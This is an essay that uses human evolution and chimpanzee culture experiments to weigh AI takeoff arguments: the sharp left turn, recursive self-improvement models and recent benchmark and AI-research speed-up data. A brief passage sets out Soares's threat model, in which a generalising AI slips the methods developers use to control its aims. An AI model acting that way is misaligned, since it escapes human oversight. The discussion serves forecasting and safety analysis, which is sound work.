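If retention made the difference, children should be much better than apes at picking up skills from one another. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* describes an experiment, published in 2012, in which the biologist Lewis Dean and colleagues gave a puzzle box to groups of preschool children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, with better rewards for longer sequences of actions. According to *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, multi-step solutions spread among the children but not the chimpanzees or monkeys. The children often imitated, taught and shared with one another, which Dean's team did not observe in the other animals.

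Chimpanzees can still learn something from others that they fail to discover on their own. For *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues installed a kind of vending machine in the enclosures of two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get food, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open while inserting the ball, and push the drawer back. None of the 66 chimpanzees managed this in three months, although about 75 balls lay nearby at all times and each group once broke the lid off to get at the peanuts.

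The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over 39 two-hour sessions, 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill, each after watching a successful chimpanzee at least nine times. The other 50 never learned it, including Maggie, who was close by for 289 successful attempts. Thieves stole the recordings of hundreds of earlier attempts, so the evidence that the chimpanzees had tried to solve the problem alone rests partly on the researchers' observations. But the later results make it hard to maintain that apes can only reinvent skills and never copy them.

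Chimpanzees can even learn improvements from each other. In *Basis for Cumulative Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees*, Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2013) gave chimpanzees straws for getting juice through a small hole. Some dipped the straw and others sucked through it, and sucking, the more efficient technique, spread by social learning. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* reports another experiment, in which most chimpanzees stuck to a laborious method they had practised, even after seeing a better one. When the researchers made the old method much less efficient, most of those who had a skilled chimpanzee to watch switched, and most of these later combined parts of the methods they had learned.

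Evidence from the wild is less direct. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* summarises the work of the primatologist Christophe Boesch, who spent more than thirty years on field studies. He compared how chimpanzees at different sites crack nuts, extract honey and catch underground termites, and argued that local groups had refined methods that chimpanzees share more widely. No one watched these refinements accumulate, so he inferred their history from present differences.

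The experiments therefore put chimpanzees on the same scale as humans, though much lower. They don't measure the r of the model, because a skill can survive in a group if even one young animal learns it, and none of the experiments ran for generations. Most of the chimpanzees in Zambia had good demonstrations and still failed, so access to knowledge isn't enough, and the cultural explanation needs a difference in brains too. That difference could have been specific to learning from others or part of a more general improvement in thinking.

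Experiments suggest that cumulative culture relies on more than faithful copying. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, Zwirner and Thornton (2015) asked chains of participants to build baskets that could carry as much rice as possible. Some participants were taught and some could imitate, but others could only examine the baskets that earlier members had made. Teaching produced sturdier baskets, but the people who saw only finished baskets improved on them just as much as the others did, even though they copied loosely. They presumably relied on their own understanding of why a basket holds rice, a general ability of the sort that a cognitive threshold might involve.

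### The sharp left turn and Pope's reply

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, used the human case to predict a "sharp left turn" in AI. He expects one team's AI to eventually generalise far beyond its training, well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. Separately, he expects the methods developers used to control its aims to fail at that point. His evidence is that natural selection worked on our ancestors continuously and never selected for rocket engineering, yet the records for speed, altitude and cargo among animals rose sharply once humans had machines.

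Soares doesn't rely on recursive self-improvement, since humans pulled ahead of other animals without being able to redesign their brains. He knew people would attribute the human leap to the invention of culture, but chose not to debate this.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), by the AI researcher Quintin Pope, addresses that objection. Pope calculates that if a brain adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the time evolution takes to make one. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. Even if human culture saved only a ten-thousandth of what people learn, knowledge would still accumulate about 100,000 times as fast through culture as through genes. The comparison is loose, because an adjustment in a brain is very different from a generation of selection, but the gap is so large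 that the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

Pope infers that our ancestors' individual abilities could have improved smoothly the whole time. On his account, progress shot up because almost everything brains learned had been lost with each generation, until culture let people pass it on. AI developers have no such waste to eliminate, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model on text that already contains much of what people have learned. They don't run a billion steps of learning, delete the result, and then slightly adjust the design.

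Developers often train a new model from scratch, which throws away what earlier models learned. Pope argues that this loses little, because each leading model uses several times as much computation as the one before. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used only a ninth as much as the newest (1/10 + 1/100 + ...), so reusing their training perfectly would add about 11%. If the factor is three, it would add 50%, which is still far less than a 100,000-fold increase.

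Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible. AI might contribute so much to AI research that progress speeds up, or AI systems might gather new training data for themselves much faster than human scientists can. But he expects both routes to be less abrupt than the human leap, which he says is not evidence for either.

### Objections to Pope

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) replied that these two routes look very much like the human one, in which people worked out how to teach others and created material for their children to learn from. He asked why AI systems that do the same shouldn't speed up by orders of magnitude.

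Mowshowitz also objected to the word "no". He argued that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, a sudden leap in AI would surely seem less likely, so the leap that did happen must make one seem at least slightly more likely. Pope replied in a comment on the response that such a gradual history was almost impossible. He argued that brains learn so fast that culture would have produced a leap whether or not minds in general are prone to leaps.

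Both can be right, because how much the human leap should change a forecast depends on how likely a gradual history was beforehand. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to a sharp left turn in AI. If a gradual human history had only a 1% chance, learning that there was a leap can raise the 30% to at most 30.3% (0.3/0.99). If it had a 40% chance, the limit is 50% (0.3/0.6). Pope's conclusion therefore requires great confidence that culture, once it began, was bound to produce a leap. There is some reason to doubt this, because in the model above a population that retains slightly too little can pass on knowledge indefinitely and still level off.

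Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher with a background in neuroscience, raised a different objection in a comment on Pope's post and developed it in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025). He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. But he thinks knowledge progresses when people produce and pass on ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on those. In his view, Pope accounts for only the first of these three ingredients. Training on human text clearly passes ideas on to AI, but the AI may lack the other two.

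His example is a group of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data from outside. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, also improved without human examples, but it had a perfect simulator that determined who had won. Software that checks formal proofs can provide a similar test in mathematics. No such test exists for running a business or planning a military campaign, where people rely on a general sense of whether an idea is coherent, and that sense improves with practice.

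In January 2025, Byrnes thought that publicly available AI models did not combine all three ingredients to any significant degree. If a later design does, he expects it to go as far beyond existing knowledge as modern people have gone beyond ancient Egypt's. He also points out that our way of life is still changing faster than any other species' has, though our brains are much the same as they were 100,000 years ago. If culture were only a one-off release of previously wasted learning, we might expect the change to slow down at some point.

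Pope agrees that AI can improve without new human data wherever it is better at judging answers than at producing them. A model can generate many answers, keep the ones that score well, and train on those. But he argues that in most fields the scores eventually stop tracking quality, and the improvement ends. Another commenter thought that this kind of learning was one of many inefficiencies in current AI, and saw no particular reason why researchers should fix it suddenly. Byrnes would bet that the transition takes longer than a single training run. He mentions perhaps a couple of years, which is gradual for software but very fast by most other standards.

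A further comment on Pope's post argued that the cultural explanation could instead imply a faster leap for AI than for humans. Early humans had to build up their knowledge from almost nothing, while AI can draw on a huge existing stock. Perhaps current systems use this stock poorly, and at some level of understanding everything on the internet becomes much more useful to them. In the model's terms, a group that improved its retention from 0.9 to 0.99 would need many generations to benefit fully, because people would first have to discover the missing items. A reader whose understanding improved by as much could find those items in an existing library.

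### What would separate the explanations

The explanations lead to different expectations about AI.

| What drove the human leap | What to expect from AI |
|---|---|
| Individual minds crossed a general threshold | abilities rise together in many fields, perhaps after a modest increase in size and without new data |
| Humans gained a way to pass on learning | no similar leap, because AI training already has this; new abilities follow new training data |
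| Humans could judge ideas and keep building on them | human-guided progress at first, then rapid growth once AI can do this by itself |

Experiments on AI could test these explanations more directly than fossils can. Developers could train models of many sizes on the same text and test them on problems that the text doesn't cover. If scores in unrelated fields all jumped at about the same model size, that would support a general threshold. Scores that rose smoothly and depended mainly on what was in the text would favor Pope's explanation.

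Researchers could test Byrnes's view by having a group of AI systems investigate a subject without human help, then repeatedly replacing them with fresh copies that get only the notes the previous group chose to keep. After enough rounds, the stock of correct results would either level off or keep growing. Growth would be weaker evidence in mathematics, where results can be checked automatically, than in a subject where the systems would have to recognise their own mistakes.

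Researchers could also look for evidence in chimpanzees by extending van Leeuwen's experiment. They could gradually replace the skilled animals with naive ones and add a step to the task whenever most of the group had mastered the previous one. If patient teaching by people let the group accumulate ever longer sequences, the main obstacle for wild chimpanzees would seem to be transmission. If the group got stuck at the same length however well people taught it, the limit would more likely be what a single chimpanzee can understand or remember.

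## What changes when the optimiser can improve itself?

Our ancestors evolved greater intelligence without being able to redesign their brains, but AI systems already do some of the work of building their successors. Before applying the human case to AI, we have to decide what corresponds to natural selection.

### Which search stands in for evolution?

The table compares natural selection with three search processes in AI development. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, nudges each of a network's weights, or parameters, in whichever direction reduces the network's errors.

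| Search | Foresight | Length of one cycle | Resources | What the next cycle inherits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | none | a generation, about 25 years | births | genes |
| Gradient descent on weights | none beyond the local slope | seconds | computing power, training data | the adjusted weights, until someone trains a new model from scratch |
| Researchers choosing designs | plans, theories, hunches | days for a small experiment, months for a new model | people, money, computing power | code, data, know-how |
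| AI systems doing research | depends on how well they judge research | seconds to months | computing power | code, data, know-how and abler AI researchers |

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes rejected the analogy forecasters often draw between natural selection and gradient descent. They draw it because neither process has foresight and both can produce minds that nobody designed in detail. Byrnes divided the analogy into three claims: that an automatic search finds the intelligent algorithm; that the search does the real design work, so programmers don't understand the result; and that the finished algorithm can think without the search, as a person can think without evolving further. He expected general AI to fit at most two of the three.

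He preferred to compare the human genome with the code that engineers write, a person's lifetime of learning with the training of a model by gradient descent, and an adult with the trained model. In this analogy, engineers take the place of evolution. Pope used a similar analogy when he compared the adjustments in a brain with the generations of selection.

One of Byrnes's reasons is that automatic search is good at finding programs that run quickly and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run but work by fairly simple principles, and people had invented every well-known one. To find a new learning algorithm as evolution did, a computer would have to let each candidate learn about the world from scratch before scoring it, which Byrnes guessed would take at least weeks or months. If each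 trial takes a month and shows only which of two versions is better, ten years of trials supply 120 bits of information, enough to tune some settings but hardly enough to design a mind. Engineers can get much more information from each trial by looking at what went wrong and forming a hypothesis.

He thought his argument was weakest for a model that leaves training with a lot of knowledge and can keep adding to it without changes to its weights. He doubted this would happen, because developers would have to solve the problem of learning twice, once in the training algorithm and once inside the model. Recent systems that work on a new problem for hours with fixed weights are closer to this case than the models of 2021 were, so his doubt now looks less justified.

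If Byrnes's comparison is right, forecasters should compare three million years of brain evolution with the history of AI designs and training methods, rather than with the progress of a single training run. Engineers search for better designs with more foresight than natural selection had, and in much shorter cycles. At most, then, we can learn from the human record how many better designs lay within reach. AI systems that do research add something new, because each search produces systems that increase the resources and skill that go into the next one.

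### Must feedback fizzle or explode?

Yudkowsky illustrated such a loop in 2008 with bonds. An investor's total payout rises in a straight line if they spend the interest, but grows exponentially if they use it to buy more bonds. He expected an AI that rewrites its own design to create a longer and more complicated loop, which would either "peter out" or explode. He thought a gentle takeoff would need "an exactly right law of diminishing returns". In a later summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, the chance of progress at anything like a human pace is "unbelievably low".

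We can test this with the simplest equation for feedback, in which ability A grows at a rate that depends on its own level:

dA/dt = A^p

If ability starts at 1, the solution is A = (1 + (1 − p)t)^(1/(1 − p)), or eᵗ when p is exactly 1.

| p | Ability at time 1 | Ability at time 1.9 | Time to reach 1,000 | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 61 | grows for ever, more and more slowly in percentage terms |
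| 0.9 | 2.59 | 5.7 | 10 | the same |
| 1 | 2.72 | 6.7 | 6.9 | steady percentage growth |
| 1.1 | 2.87 | 8.2 | 5.0 | infinite at time 10 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | 1.9 | infinite at time 2 |

Returns clearly diminish when p is 0.5, because doubling an AI's ability speeds up its progress by only 41%. Each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before, but growth never stops, and ability reaches 36 at time 10 and about 2,600 at time 100. Growth continues even if p is −1, which means more capable systems make slower progress, though ability then reaches only about 14 by time 100. Every value of p below 1 gives sustained growth without an explosion, so a gentle takeoff doesn't depend on one exact value of p.

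Only a constant percentage growth rate requires an exact value of p, which is 1. Even then, small departures from 1 hardly matter over a limited range. Ability takes 10, 6.9 and 5 units of time to grow a thousandfold when p is 0.9, 1 and 1.1 respectively, although it eventually becomes infinite only in the last case.

The equation also doesn't specify the unit of time, so p alone doesn't determine how fast takeoff is. If the unit is a week, an AI with p = 0.5 improves a thousandfold in about fourteen months, which is a fast takeoff despite diminishing returns. If the unit is a decade, an AI with p = 1 grows exponentially but takes 69 years to improve that much, which is a slow takeoff.

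In the comments on a second post, Yudkowsky defended his claim partly by arguing that people can manage only a narrow range of speeds, so an AI would be either so slow that it seemed stuck or so fast that people couldn't react. He compared that range to the temperatures at which people can live, which are rare in the universe. This argument is more plausible than the claim about the shape of the curve. His best supporting point was that computers had improved exponentially while people with unchanging brains did the research, so it would be odd if the pace stayed the same once the improving computers did the research. That is a good reason to expect the pace to change, but we can't infer from it how much.

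### Goetz's objection

Goetz called the claim about an exact law Yudkowsky's most important and controversial one. He thought it was intuitive only if nothing in the process counteracts growth. He also objected to treating AI's speed as if it could be anything. He argued that takeoff will start at a human pace, whatever happens later, because people will do all the early work of improving AI, perhaps for many years, and even a very capable AI will need the human economy for a while.

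His main argument was that the growth of knowledge reinforces itself only while knowledge keeps spreading into new subjects. Someone who keeps working on one problem, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, gets logarithmic returns, so each equal step forward takes several times as much effort as the last. The same would apply to an AI trying to improve itself, since that is also one problem.

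Feedback adds very little under such a law. Suppose ability is the natural logarithm of all the effort spent so far, and starts at 1. If effort arrives at a constant rate of 1, ability reaches 6.9 after 1,000 units of time. With feedback, so that effort arrives at a rate equal to current ability, it reaches only about 9.0 in the same time. Logarithmic returns are the strongest form of diminishing returns anyone raised in the exchange, and they would make recursive self-improvement a minor event.

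Yudkowsky answered that historical evidence had nearly ruled out such a law, since our ancestors' brains had grown only a few times larger on the way to human intelligence. He also thought that returns depend on the search method. Another commenter had pointed out that people's chess ratings rise roughly in proportion to hours of study, while programs need exponentially more computing power for the same rise. Yudkowsky attributed the difference to programs searching through raw moves while people learned the regularities of the game. On this view, Goetz's law might apply to a crude AI but not to one that understood its own design.

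Yudkowsky then asked Goetz for a plausible mechanism, other than diminishing returns, that would hold an AI back. In his view, bureaucracy slows human economies only because people are foolish and have conflicting incentives, and he expected an AI to remove any such obstacle. Goetz compared this to a tribesman's belief that good government would solve every problem. He argued that societies grow more complicated as they grow more capable, until their members can again barely foresee the results of their actions, and that AIs would do the same.

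Neither had any measurements. Goetz wanted equations with specific numbers before he would accept that an explosion was almost inevitable, and he asked how Yudkowsky could call a gentle path unlikely while denying that anyone could calculate the path. Yudkowsky replied that astronomers can estimate the size of the region an asteroid must pass through to hit Earth without knowing the asteroid's exact path. But astronomers can calculate that size from a theory of orbits. The equation above suggests that the range of conditions leading to a gentle path is large.

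### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) used diminishing returns to make a fuller case against the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. He notes that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years even with a doubling every two years. Most advocates therefore have in mind a curve like the one for p = 1.5. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

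Thorstad considers this so unusual that it needs very strong evidence, and warns against assuming that rapid growth will continue. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

He also argues that in nearly all research, the easy discoveries are made first and later ones are harder. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty newly approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. His example closest to AI is Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the progress a given amount of chip research produced fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept to the trend only by using far more labour and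 capital.

These examples show that research gets harder, but recursive self-improvement also makes more researchers available. A model from the economics of innovation, which Ord sets out, includes both effects:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With a constant number of human researchers, any β above zero makes percentage growth slow down, as Thorstad expects. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. This gives

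dA/dt = A^(1 + λ − β)

up to a constant. The p of the earlier equation is therefore 1 + λ − β, and growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) arrives at the same condition, leaving out possible shortages of computing power and data for simplicity.

Thorstad's figures for Moore's law easily meet this condition. Hardware capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteenfold rise in difficulty means that each doubling took about 14% more research than the last. If each doubling of chip speed also doubled the work done by AI researchers running on those chips, their labour would grow far faster than the difficulty. The first doubling would take two years, the next about 1.1 years and the next about eight months, and the infinite series of doublings would take 4.7 years in total.

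The calculation is unrealistic as a forecast because it assumes that chip-making needs only thought. Real chips also need new factories, a lot of capital and room for improvement within the laws of physics. But the calculation does show that falling research productivity alone doesn't rule out an explosion. Thorstad's better point is that growth has to continue over many orders of magnitude, which a favourable ratio of λ to β in the past doesn't guarantee.

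Much recent work focuses on software because it can improve without new factories. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concludes from estimates of past returns to research that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Forethought's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulates this feedback loop with computing power held fixed. The results depend on how much AI initially speeds up software progress, the returns to further research, and how far software is from its ultimate limits.

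The returns are hard to measure precisely enough to tell whether progress would speed up or slow down. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and ten doublings take just under six years. If the values are swapped, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and ten take about twenty years. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, from the research group Epoch AI, finds the evidence for accelerating returns suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models may have the wrong form. If AI researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments on a fixed stock of chips, for instance, adding more researchers won't help much and λ will be low.

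Ability also depends on more than efficiency. Ord points out that such a model describes an explosion of *labour*, since it multiplies AI researchers without making any of them cleverer. He considers it something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on its own intelligence. But even unlimited labour might achieve little in subjects where nobody can reliably tell good answers from bad ones.

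### How long does each round take?

The equations so far treat feedback as instantaneous, but an AI can't use an improvement until someone has found it, tested it and built it into the next system. Goetz noticed in 2008 that the growth of human culture resembles recursive self-improvement, except that its generations stay long, while an AI's might keep getting shorter. Ord has since worked out how much this matters. He calls the time taken by one cycle of improvement the generation time.

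If p = 2 and feedback is instantaneous, ability that starts at 1 becomes infinite at time 1. If each round instead takes one unit of time and adds the square of current ability at the end, the values after successive rounds are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. Growth is still extremely fast, but ability is finite after any finite number of rounds. Ord proves that ability can become infinite by a fixed date only if the rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. In that case, even adding the same small amount each round makes ability infinite.

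Eth and Davidson argue that rounds of improvement could get shorter, because better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past. Ord agrees that the time per round could fall a long way but expects each kind of improvement to reach a minimum time. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, better training methods take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process would take decades. The quickest kinds of improvement change only a small part of the system, so their gains would probably run out unless the slower kinds also advanced.

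A minimum doubling time changes the shape of a takeoff more than its danger. Suppose the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last. A thousandfold gain then takes about four years, and so does any larger gain. If no doubling can take less than three months, the thousandfold gain takes just over five years. Once doublings reach that minimum, growth is exponential, at sixteenfold a year. Ord thinks a similar pattern is plausible, in which growth starts at a human pace, accelerates as machines take over, continues exponentially at machine speed and then levels off at some limit. The negative feedback that Goetz wanted would come in the last phase, possibly far above human level.

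Ord also warns that a few months of data can't confirm or exclude an explosion. Growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months look like the start of one, but if they keep rising by 10 percentage points a month, ability never becomes infinite. The outcome depends on how returns and generation times change over the whole process.

### What could ancestral brains tell us about the loop?

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the feedback loop with three quantities: the gain in research productivity from more capable AI, the rate at which further improvements get harder to find, and the delay before an improvement speeds up research. Human evolution could help us estimate how quickly improvements get harder to find, because evolution also had to find successive improvements to a mind.

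Human evolution doesn't give us a precise estimate of how quickly improvements get harder to find. To see why, we can apply the economists' equation to brain volume, with selection pressure in place of research labour. On Gingerich's fitted line, volume grew at a constant percentage rate, rising about 3.5-fold in three million years. If selection pressure was constant, β is zero, meaning improvements did not get harder. If pressure also rose 3.5-fold, β equals λ. If it rose tenfold, β is about 1.8 times λ. For AI, the first result would mean accelerating growth and the last would mean slowing growth. No one knows which is closest to the truth, and brain volume is only a rough proxy for ability.

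Ancestral brains also provide weak evidence about limits. Their growth did not slow as they approached modern size, so there is no sign of a ceiling just above human level. Yudkowsky similarly asked why diminishing returns should stop progress at or before human level rather than far beyond it. But we can't tell from skulls how much further improvement was possible.

The first quantity, the gain from abler AI, is the strength of the feedback. We can't estimate it from the human record, because we would need to see how much faster the search for better minds went when the searchers were cleverer. Natural selection did not search any better as our ancestors became cleverer. Rivalry and mate choice may have formed a kind of feedback loop, but its strength depended on how our ancestors competed and reproduced. The strength of AI's loop depends on how well AI systems can invent algorithms and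 run experiments, so we could learn almost nothing about it even from a perfect measurement of the human loop.

We also can't use the delay between human generations to estimate how long developers need to train the next model. An improvement to an ancestor's brain could spread only as children were born, grew up and had children of their own, which took 25 years.

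## Does AI progress so far resemble the human case?

AI progress is much better documented than the evolution of human intelligence. Developers and outside testers publish dated scores for each new system, and they often know roughly how much computing power went into it. This record can't show what happens once AI is far above human level, but each position in the debate also implies something about how AI will progress before then.

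| Position | Before human level | Around human level and beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: steady returns and feedback | progress need not slow down | an AI that improves its own design pulls far ahead |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: a threshold | some important ability is missing or too weak | many abilities arrive together |
| Hanson | many small improvements spread between projects | the whole economy speeds up together |
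| Christiano | usefulness rises steadily because developers aim for it | slightly weaker systems transform the world first |
| Pope | abilities follow the training data | any acceleration is less abrupt than the human one |
| Byrnes | AI depends on people to judge ideas | rapid growth once AI can judge ideas and build on them |
| Thorstad | each advance takes more research than the last | growth falls short of an explosion |

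Rising scores are consistent with every row of the table, including Thorstad's, because growing investment can offset growing difficulty for a long time. To distinguish between the rows, it is more useful to know the shape of the rise, whether different abilities improve together, and how much AI speeds up its own development.

### A broad index

A test stops being useful for comparing the best systems once they all get nearly everything right. In October 2025, Epoch AI therefore introduced its Capabilities Index, which combines each system's results on at least four tests, drawn from more than three dozen. The method estimates each test's difficulty using systems that took several tests, then gives every system a single score. Globaia, which plots the index, notes that the scale is arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5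 at 150, so only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful.

Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, although the estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. A later Epoch AI analysis found a linear rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year.

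On this measure, AI progress looks continuous, with one change of slope. Its closest counterpart in the human lineage is brain volume, which also kept growing without slowing down near its modern level. But the change in AI's slope roughly coincides with reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. If these caused it, progress sped up because developers changed how they searched and what they rewarded. Yudkowsky's 2008 account assumed that how evolution searched and what it rewarded had not changed much.

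The pressure on AI has not been constant either. In an invented example, developers use four times as much computing power each year and the index rises by 14 points a year. Each point then takes four times as much computing power as it did a year earlier. That would not necessarily mean that returns are falling, because equal steps on the index could represent ever larger gains in ability. Epoch AI can use data on training to estimate how much of the improvement came from more computing power and how much from better software, but nobody can make a comparable estimate for *Homo erectus*.

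### How a smooth rise can look like a jump

Progress looks more sudden on single tests. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently an AI learns to solve puzzles in unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

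Steadily improving ability could produce the same scores. A score of 0.5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 199. If ability rises in equal steps on a scale like the one used for chess ratings, each step multiplies the odds by the same factor. The table shows the scores if the odds triple every month.

| Months after release | Calculated score | Best recorded score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1.5% | |
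| 2 | 4% | |
| 3 | 12% | |
| 4 | 29% | 30% |
| 5.3 | 63% | 63% |
| 7 | 92% | |

The score gains one percentage point in the first month and more than 25 points between the fourth and fifth months, although the underlying improvement is the same in both periods. Once the system can solve nearly all the puzzles, the score levels off again. The calculation simplifies by treating the scores as chances of success, and the factor of three comes from fitting those same scores. Three scores are too few to show that ability improved at a steady rate. Still, a climb like this one can happen without a sudden change in the system.

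Over the same half-year, Epoch's trend implies a rise of about seven points, roughly a third of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 may have risen so much faster than on most tests because it was new. If developers had never trained their systems for such puzzles, they could have made easy gains once they started. That would be a small-scale version of Christiano's explanation of the human leap, in which rapid progress follows a change in what the search optimizes for. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, however, saw something more general in the result and called it "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance".

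The software around a model matters too. On the day GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, it also scored 99.9% when run with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Measured in odds, that difference is larger than the whole improvement since March. Both tests used the same model, so a system's performance can change enormously without any change to the model itself.

Neither series measures power over the world. Live Science reports the foundation's own warning that closed, predictable puzzles don't capture the complexity of real life. Epoch's index is broader, but it also consists of tests. Both series come closest to measuring individual cognitive ability, and in the human lineage power over the world lagged far behind that ability. People 50,000 years ago might have scored about as well as we do on unfamiliar puzzles, yet they had no farms or cities.

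### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, uses a measure closer to ordinary work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In METR's table of January 2026, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 5 hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

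According to METR's January figures, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The first rate amounts to less than fourfold growth in a year, and the second to about seventeenfold. Later estimates, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, put the doubling time at about four months, or eightfold growth in a year. Epoch AI also found that growth on METR's measure sped up by 40% in October 2024.

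This growth is exponential in hours but roughly linear on the logarithmic scale Epoch AI uses, so the choice of scale matters here as it did for skulls. Longer horizons may also exaggerate how much the model itself has improved. If one mistake ruins a task with many steps, halving the error rate doubles the number of steps a model can get through. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps in a row, and one that makes a mistake on 0.5% has the same chance of completing 138.

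METR also considers any measurement above 16 hours, or about two working days, unreliable with its current tasks. It estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in spring 2026. Research projects take weeks or months, so the tasks can't reliably measure the range that matters most for whether AI can improve AI. A long horizon also doesn't show that a system can work unsupervised, since the horizon is the length of task at which the system fails half the time.

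### Do abilities rise together?

If AI had recently crossed a general cognitive threshold, scores in unrelated fields should have jumped together, but the latest models improved unevenly. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on some of OpenAI's biology tests and moderately better at cybersecurity. It made a huge gain on a test of how quickly it can train a small language model, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims gains of 5.2 points on a test of professional work and 9 points on a test of scientific work.

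This pattern fits Pope's view, that abilities follow training, better than it fits the idea of a general threshold. But the evidence covers only one step between two related models, and most of the figures are OpenAI's own. Sequitur Research, an outside group, found large improvements in biology where OpenAI found almost none.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable model, bear on Byrnes's view. Teams of experts used the model on difficult biology assignments with a 16-hour limit. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without AI. Their equivalent estimate for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. Most participants said they couldn't have finished in time without the AI. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model showed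 "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For example, it cited research that was only superficially relevant and mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas.

Byrnes thinks AI needs three things before its knowledge can grow without people, one of which is the ability to judge which ideas are good. This evidence suggests that AI is still weak at this, at least in biology. The same exercise supports Ngo's point that people can get a lot of value from a system with large gaps, because they can supply what it lacks.

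### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the company used its own models to produce the ratings. The share also doesn't measure how much faster the work went. If Claude led many easy tasks that had never caused delays, the share could rise quickly without much effect on the pace.

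METR later estimated that AI accelerated Anthropic's AI research and development by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, according to Mowshowitz. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, also gives a figure of about two and stresses that many uncertainties remain. METR's estimate concerns a model that Anthropic was using internally, reasonably close in ability to Mythos 5.2.

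Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its safety policy's threshold for AI that accelerates the company's own progress. Mowshowitz objected that METR's estimate left Anthropic no grounds for confidence in that decision. Anthropic made the decision itself, although some of the evidence for a large speed-up came from outside the company.

At 1.9 times the normal pace, a year of progress takes just over six months. That would be a large effect, but it could be a one-off gain. A single estimate of the current speed can't show whether feedback more than offsets the growing difficulty of research.

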